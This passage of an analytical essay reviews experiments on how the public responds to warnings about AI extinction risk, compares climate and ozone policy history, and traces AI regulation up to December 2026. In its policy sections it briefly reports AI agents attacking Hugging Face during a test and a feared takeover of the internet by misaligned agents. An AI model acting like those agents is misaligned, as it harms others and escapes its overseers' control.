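The scores add up to zero because everyone makes one positive and one negative choice. So some messages will score below zero even if people like all of them. People who liked the extinction message least might have given it seven out of ten and the others eight or nine, or they might have found all four dull. The method ranks the messages but can't show whether any of them is good.

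An average can also hide a message's strongest supporters. One of the ten people in the example found extinction the most compelling subject, and organizers recruiting a few thousand volunteers may care more about that person than about the other nine.

Participants in the real test did not have to act on the messages they liked. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Jobs, the winning theme, may therefore be a poor choice for getting people to write to a politician.

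Three messages per theme is also very few. One mental health message, in which a user says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better message about extinction might have done better too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style. They call existential risk the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

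The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to press governments for stricter AI rules. They had already argued that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, and the test supports that strategy. However, they also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. The test took place almost a year before the alarm of September 2026, and extinction may have seemed more remote at the time of the test.

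Their strategy is to begin with harms people already recognise and use anger about them to get broader rules. Outrage over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots might lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which could later cover more dangerous systems. The researchers admit that such a campaign could achieve only parental controls. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs may also seem dishonest and lose people's trust when they find out.

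### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues think people reject messages about extinction partly because they don't like to think about dying. Their explanation draws on terror management theory, which the psychologist Jeff Greenberg and others developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's beliefs. They may play down, avoid or reject the reminder. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore get people's attention but lead most of them to dismiss the message.

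The message test can't show whether this explanation is right. Someone might choose extinction as the least compelling theme because it frightens them or because they think it won't happen. Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives. They also concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this psychology applies to AI.

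In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues published an attempt by 21 laboratories to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments. They found that reminding people of death had little or no effect. Defenders of the theory dispute how the team analysed the data.

Nuclear war is also a difficult case for the theory, since it is at least as deadly a subject as AI, yet it topped YouGov's 2023 list of extinction worries. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack that influenced public opinion. They argue that its viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that people reject warnings about AI because the danger is unfamiliar, and that death may have little to do with it.

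### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and cites critics in the *Washington Post* who complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others.

Biased software and fake pornography already hurt people. Ministers have limited time, funders limited money and newspapers limited space, so it is reasonable to worry that attention to machines that don't exist yet will leave less for the people AI is harming now.

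In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge with three experiments in 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, or how much they would matter.

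Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of present harms, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual statistical test by chance.

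| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Passes the corrected test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | 0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | 0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | 0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | 0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | 0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly fails |
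| Impact | Third | 1–10 | 0.11 | No |

If extinction headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce that result. Judging by the reported P value, the true effect on impact in that experiment was probably between −0.2 and 0.4, so a large drop is unlikely.

Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. But they gave both about the same score for impact, which is strange, since human extinction would matter more than misinformation. Perhaps many people gave anything very bad a high score, or didn't really picture what extinction would involve.

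These experiments are good evidence that someone can read about extinction and still worry about bias. But participants could give every danger the top rating, so the experiments can't show how dangers compete for scarce things such as news space and ministers' time. They also measured the effect of five headlines on one occasion, not of years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

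*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether politicians focus on the distant future, whether talk of existential risk caused that focus, and whether it could crowd out work on current harms. It concludes that this charge is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. That isn't conclusive, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without such talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms harder to see.

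### Before and after a warning

One of these tests used a CNN interview in which Stuart Russell argued that AI experiments must pause. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, showed the interview to 50 Americans. It asked them before and after to name three events that might cause human extinction within a century. After watching, 48 percent named AI for the first time or ranked it higher. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by about nine percentage points, and their concern rose by 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

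The median estimate rose much less than the average, so a few viewers who changed their minds dramatically probably account for much of the nine-point increase. Russell seems to have had little effect on many others.

Six other groups of 50 saw different items. An article in *The Economist* scored highest on the first measure, at 52 percent, and two Fox News items scored lowest, at around 30 percent. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. But in a group of 50, 52 percent is only one or two people more than 48 percent, and even the gap between *The Economist* and Fox News could be partly chance. The items also differed in length, argument and speaker, so trust is only one possible reason for the gap.

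Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for AI development to be shut down raised the average estimate the most, by 11 points. This suggests that such a blunt message doesn't mainly make people defensive, since the article would then probably have done worst.

The Observatory ran an earlier study with 500 American and Dutch adults, again with 50 people for each article or video. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos raised it more than articles did. People who had become more aware of the danger widely supported government regulation of AI, but the warnings didn't make them more likely to want the military involved.

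In both studies, the same people answered the same questions twice within a few minutes, with a warning in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. Neither study had a comparison group that watched something else. The Observatory also didn't check whether the effects lasted, though it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a study with the same design, held at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed a survey both before and after. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies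 carried on largely unimpeded.

The average answer rose by just six points, from about 51 percent to 57 percent. People chose from ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and 61 percent of them stayed in the same range. The median rose from 50 percent to 70 percent, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median could move only by whole ranges.

People who knew the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are far too few to tell whether that is right.

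The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the 89 respondents agreed with the 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent agreed. People who attend an evening talk with "everyone dies" in the title have mostly thought about the matter already, and those who disliked the talk may have left without filling in the second survey. The survey was also a measure of Soares's own persuasiveness. The results are weak evidence of how the same talk would affect people at a town meeting.

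### Longer articles and single sentences

A May 2024 study provides much better evidence because it had a comparison group. Researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI. Some read nothing else, while others also read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described how AI could help health care, jobs, education and public safety, and the other described what could go wrong in the same areas.

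Everyone then rated AI's future effect on these areas and on their quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the one on risks lowered it by 0.80. The article on risks may simply have been better, so it isn't clear that bad news is always twice as powerful.

The article on risks raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points on a similar scale, about a quarter of its effect on what people expected from AI. The article on benefits had no clear effect on support for regulation. Evidently, people can become much more pessimistic about AI without becoming much more supportive of any particular remedy. The risk article also lowered people's general faith in science.

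These articles dealt mostly with everyday harms, so the experiment shows little about warnings of extinction. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did mention the end of humanity, but only in a single sentence. It compared a "social progress" message with a "Pandora's box" message about AI's many dangers. Support for developing AI was 59 percent among people who read the first message, 55 percent among those who read the second, and 58 percent among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots beside the text had no effect by themselves. The difference between these results and the later ones suggests that people need more than a sentence to change their minds, though the public also knew much less about AI at the time of the earlier experiment.

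### Fear, hope and a single victim

Russell wanted his listeners to be scared, inspired and determined all at once. An Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, who posted the results under a first name only, comes close to testing that combination. The experiment divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a version of an article explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first version focused only on the danger, the second emphasised promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

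The frightening version raised people's sense of the danger most, followed by the mixed version and then the hopeful one. In the comparison group, which read no article, 2 percent of people gave existential risk from AI the highest score, 7 out of 7, compared with 9 percent of those who read the frightening version. Those readers were also a third as likely as the comparison group to call the risk extremely low. This suggests that people don't deny a danger as soon as someone reminds them of death, although denial might set in later.

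All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily be chance. Those readers were also more likely to think regulation would work, which fits the research on efficacy, and they found the article more credible. But the frightening article did most to raise support for a six-month pause in AI development. That makes some sense, because people favor a pause when they think the danger is close and a regulator when they think somebody can manage it.

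Johanna also asked whether people intended to read more or talk to someone about AI risk in the next six months. Both the frightening and the hopeful article raised these intentions slightly, and people who felt either emotion more strongly also had stronger intentions. However, people may not act on their intentions, and the study didn't check whether they did. It also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without clear hypotheses.

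Readers need something to picture, even when the subject is frightening. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of this, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Half the stories followed one victim, and half gave statistics about many victims.

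Every story increased concern. Stories about one victim increased it by 0.06 points more, a very small difference. Readers found these stories more vivid, which accounted for most of the difference, but vividness wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause.

Extinction is a difficult subject for this technique because it could kill billions of people but hasn't killed anyone so far. But the most compelling story in the study was a fictional one about someone killed by a nerve agent designed with AI, while the other stories came from news reports. Invented victims can apparently still be persuasive. However, readers may remember the victim and misunderstand the danger, as with the Terminator robots in the *Telegraph*.

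### Understanding, concern and urgency

A warning can make people more worried without improving their understanding of what might go wrong. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) may have found an example of this. The study analysed answers from 815 Americans who had read seven or eight pages about AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", while others used words such as "mechanisms" instead. The change made little or no difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control or whether AI is good for society.

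A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet on catastrophic risks, which did change their views substantially and seems to have increased their concern. It also made them describe chatbots in more human terms in a short writing task. The packet seems to have encouraged them to think of a chatbot as a sort of person, which many computer scientists would call a step backwards.

These results suggest that calling AI a new kind of being, as Hinton does, probably won't alarm an audience much by itself, though it may annoy Gary Marcus. Hou and colleagues leave open whether human-like language has an effect when people hear it every day for years.

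Researchers seldom measure understanding directly. The FrameWorks Institute did so in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which asked people to define AI in their own words before and after they read various definitions. Some initially thought that AI is conscious and acts on its own. The two best definitions made people more likely to say that AI finds patterns in data and less likely to describe it as conscious. Only 21 percent of all participants said that their understanding had changed. A better definition of AI might lower concern about a takeover among people who think the danger requires a conscious machine. Communicators would then have to explain that AI can be dangerous without being conscious, as Russell tries to do with the story of King Midas.

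Urgency is different again, because people can understand a danger and worry about it without feeling that anyone needs to act soon. Experiments on other subjects show that feelings and policy opinions don't always change together. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a program that helps people write a story about their own life after a policy failure. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily life. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject or used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

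| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Issue felt closer, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Issue felt closer, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for policy, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for policy, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

The numbers are in standard deviations. The program made both problems feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed policy opinions much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding divides people more. They also measured opinions in more detail in the second experiment, which may have helped them detect a change. The effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the issue.

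Like satellite security, AI does not yet divide the parties very deeply, so a message that makes it feel close might also change opinions on policy. But many Americans already want strict rules. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 65 percent of poll respondents wanted required government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent preferred voluntary review. AIPI campaigns for AI safety, so the poll's wording calls for some caution. Still, a message can't do much to persuade people who already agree. They lack a reason to put AI ahead of rent or medical bills. None of the experiments on AI warnings reports whether voters who heard one ranked AI higher among their concerns and kept it there.

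### When the example is real

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious found that conservatives were unmoved by warnings from the heads of AI companies but took a real incident seriously. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it.

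In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the August round, the full story of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face came out, and the firm replaced the three executives with it in the script. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They stopped treating talk of catastrophic risk as an implausible attempt to scare them.

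This result helps explain why the extinction message did so badly in October 2025, when campaigners had no comparable incident to describe. But this isn't a proper experiment, because the August groups were different people and the firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. Any of these changes might have helped, and focus groups are too small to show which ones did.

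Participants in the July round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants people to approve of safety tests may therefore not need to mention extinction. Engagious also found that conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general.

Most of the experiments on AI risk test a warning without a reply, so they probably overstate how far it would move people in a real argument, where they also hear from the other side. Some optimistic messages are better received than others. The August groups disbelieved a script that promised miracles in health, food and the economy. But the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 18 percent of Americans disagreed with a quotation predicting enormous gains in quality of life from faster scientific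 progress. The two messages differed in how much they promised, and people who like new medicines but distrust technology companies could agree with the second.

The audience has changed since the earlier tests. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, without suggesting any. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who mention AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The participants came from an online panel that doesn't represent the whole country, but the rise is too large to be due to chance. If people new to the idea respond most to a warning, as they did at Harvard, the same interview with Russell would probably change fewer minds today than it did in 2023.

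### Nobody has tested the climate comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested whether comparing AI with climate change affects what people think about AI. Russell's remark is therefore a guess about persuasion, as are the objections from people who expect the comparison to annoy the left, the right or both.

The closest tests are only loosely relevant. The Doomsday packet used by Hou and colleagues included a passage likening AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but it also contained pages of other warnings, so the comparison's own effect is unknown. Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI's effects on the environment, which is a different subject.

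A good experiment would need at least three versions of the same short text. One would say that AI deserves the kind of concern people ought to have about climate change, another would mention pandemics and nuclear war instead, and a third would make no comparison. Readers would say how worried they were, how soon they expected the danger and whether they supported a particular law. Their answers about timing would show whether the climate comparison makes the danger seem further off. If it does, the comparison could raise concern while reducing urgency.

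The experiment would have to be large, because the versions would differ by only a few words. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions, researchers would need about 1,570 people for each, or about 4,700 for all three. They would need several times as many to find out whether Democrats and Republicans react differently, which is the main question for people who worry about the comparison. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their three experiments, so a test on this scale is quite feasible.

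## Does public alarm bring earlier government action?

Public alarm can get governments to make promises quickly, but binding rules have depended more on what they would cost and who would oppose them. Russell told BBC News that the world had waited too long to act on climate change, and he thought a little fear would help people avoid the same mistake with AI. He was right about the delay, but it is less clear that too little fear caused it.

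### From James Hansen to Paris

Scientists had warned American presidents about carbon dioxide since the 1960s, but the issue became front-page news only in June 1988. On a very hot day in Washington during a severe drought, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent sure the warming trend was not natural variation. Days later, a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

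| Year | Event | What it bound governments to do | Global fossil fuel emissions (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony | Nothing | 22 |
| 1992 | United Nations climate convention | Report emissions | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Cut emissions, for rich countries that ratified it | 24 |
| 2005 | Kyoto takes effect without the United States | The same | 30 |
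| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Set a target and report on it, but not meet it | 35 |
| 2024 | | | 38 |

Governments responded fairly quickly at first, signing the convention four years after Hansen spoke, but rich countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 2005, the deadline for the Toronto target, global emissions were more than a third higher than in 1988. More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since Hansen's testimony. Emissions might have grown even faster without the agreements, but governments did not act in time.

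American climate policy has weakened even as the public has become more worried, which suggests that too little fear was not the problem. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about global warming was 35 percent in 1989, 25 percent in 2011 and 44 percent in 2026, close to the record. In 2025 Congress repealed many of the clean energy subsidies it had passed three years earlier, and in January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. The worried Americans were mostly Democrats while Republicans were in power, and politicians care less about the national average than about the opinions of people who might vote for them.

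### Doubt, cost and free riding

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway offer the best-known rival explanation in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They describe how a few eminent physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming in turn. These men distrusted government regulation and had mostly made their names in other fields. Their method came from the tobacco industry, where an executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." The industry didn't have to prove that smoking was safe as long as the question seemed open.

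Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a publicity plan in which they counted it as a victory if average citizens came to recognise "uncertainties" in climate science.

This explanation is partly compatible with Russell's, because doubt works by making people less afraid. But it suggests that somebody needs to expose who is funding the doubt, since more warnings may achieve little until then if an industry pays people to answer every one.

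Doubt alone doesn't explain why governments have been slow to act on climate change. Singer and others also attacked ozone science, yet governments signed a strong ozone treaty. China's emissions roughly quadrupled between 1988 and 2015, and organised denial had little to do with that. The country was getting richer by burning coal, its cheapest fuel.

Cost and free riding explain government action better than public alarm does. In July 1997, before the Kyoto negotiations had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries without also binding developing ones. Senators who accepted the science voted the same way as senators who doubted it. They preferred that other countries stop burning fuel first. When the price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s, governments and companies installed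 far more of them, including in places where few people worried about the climate.

The three explanations overlap, since the public's willingness to pay rises with fear and falls with doubt. Nobody can rerun the history of climate policy with a more frightened public to test them. Still, cost and free riding probably caused most of the delay, and organised doubt added to it, especially in the United States. More fear in 1988 might have produced a stronger convention, but it would not have made solar panels cheap.

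### Why ozone was different

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. Then progress slowed. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, and NASA turned satellite data into pictures of what became known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the British report. They agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs and later tightened this to a near-total ban.

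The picture of the ozone hole helped, although negotiators officially disregarded the hole because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. The threat of skin cancer, which people could imagine getting, also helped. Ronald Reagan, whose administration backed the treaty, had had skin cancers removed from his nose.

Cheap substitutes helped too, but many were not ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and increased it again when regulation looked likely. The treaty relied on substitutes and also created a market for them. It discouraged free riding by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

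| What helped | Ozone | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid image | The hole | Fires and floods, though each has other causes too | Incidents, but little to photograph |
| A threat to one's own health | Skin cancer | Heat and smoke, for some people | Harm from chatbots, for some people |
| A cheap substitute | Soon after the treaty | Only recently, and mainly for electricity | Narrow programs, for some uses |
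| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes, among the most advanced companies |
| A way to penalise free riders | Trade restrictions | Very little | Perhaps restrictions on chips |

AI has the two political advantages but largely lacks the three things that moved the public and the manufacturers. The lack of a substitute matters most. Chemists in 1987 knew that a replacement for CFCs had to cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone. Rules on AI might likewise push companies to invent safer systems, but the companies would not have such a clear target.

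### Promises about AI, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Russell said on a World Economic Forum podcast that many people mistook the proposal for a ban on AI research. He wanted a pause so that slow-moving governments could catch up.

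No leading company paused, and Dario Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the dangers of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for research, but it doesn't address Russell's reason for a pause, which was to allow time for regulation.

Governments responded quickly to the alarm. That summer Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta agreed to safety rules brokered by the Biden administration, as Fortune (2023) reported. In October Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

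Only Biden's order was binding, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. By February 2026, the international summits that began at Bletchley had produced only voluntary agreements from technology companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Lawmakers later added duties for the makers of general-purpose models while the public was arguing about those models, which suggests that alarm is more effective when a bill already exists.

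In October 2025 Russell and about 800 others signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. Sam Altman and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, did not sign the letter. Russell told Whitworth that investors would not tolerate "anyone who has second thoughts". Despite the letter, Trump issued an order against state AI laws that December, and in February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring public safety plans. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

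### The alarm of 2026

The administration became more cautious before most of the public alarm. In May it signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change. In June Trump created a voluntary process for companies to show the government their models before release.

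The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a model, Fable 5, three days after its release because tests had shown that it was alarmingly good at cyberattacks. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Officials had acted quickly, before any disaster had occurred, but they made no permanent rule.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.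 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

As drafted, the bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The alarm peaked in September. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be needed to stop a global race. Coxon was still optimistic about cooperation because "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible, according to The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

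Amodei's essay came out the same month. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He compares this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
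2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for limits, but Trump refused, answering that "whoever wins AI wins".

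Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The ban would cover systems that merely "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so companies might argue in court about whether they had already built one. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules.

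On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to verify them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common method of testing. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

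Trump did sign something binding about AI that day. It was an order telling federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence".

### What had followed by December

| Date | Measure or appeal | Legally binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | No | No leading company paused |
| October 2023 | Biden's order on safety tests | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
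| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | No | Further summits, voluntary promises |
| October 2025 | Call to ban superintelligence | No | No federal ban |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it passes | In committee |
| September 2026 | Amodei's three steps | No | Anthropic is acting on the first |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill | Only if it passes | Not passed |
| September 2026 | White House accord | No | Companies police themselves |

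On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, probably the clearest case of public feeling about AI turning into rules. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, so some of the 56 percent may have been angry about electricity bills rather than afraid of superintelligence.

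At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay, this time about laws. He proposed independent tests, letting the government block unsafe models, and possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams reports that Casar replied that blog posts were nice but "Laws are better".

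Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked Dario Amodei's essay but didn't trust his company, Anthropic. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft in October that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. In June the company had called for the government to have that power, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company could delay action by publicly agreeing about the danger while lobbying for weak laws, and a frightened public would find this harder to notice than outright denial.

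Congress had passed none of the main safety bills by 4 December. More than two dozen House members had formed a bipartisan group on AI safety, and Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that states could keep stricter laws. Lawmakers still disagreed about which ideas to adopt and whether federal law should override state laws, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

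Democrats will have enough votes in the new Congress to hold hearings, but not to pass laws without Republican support. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

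Lau and colleagues also report that leaders of both parties wanted to use the year-end defence bill to limit chip sales to China. Fear of China may therefore lead Congress to act on AI sooner than fear of AI itself would.

It is too early to call any of this a failure. Less than five months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the ozone treaty came 28 months after the discovery of the hole. However, 28 months is a long time if Russell is right that human-level AI is one to four years away.

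### Waiting for a Chernobyl

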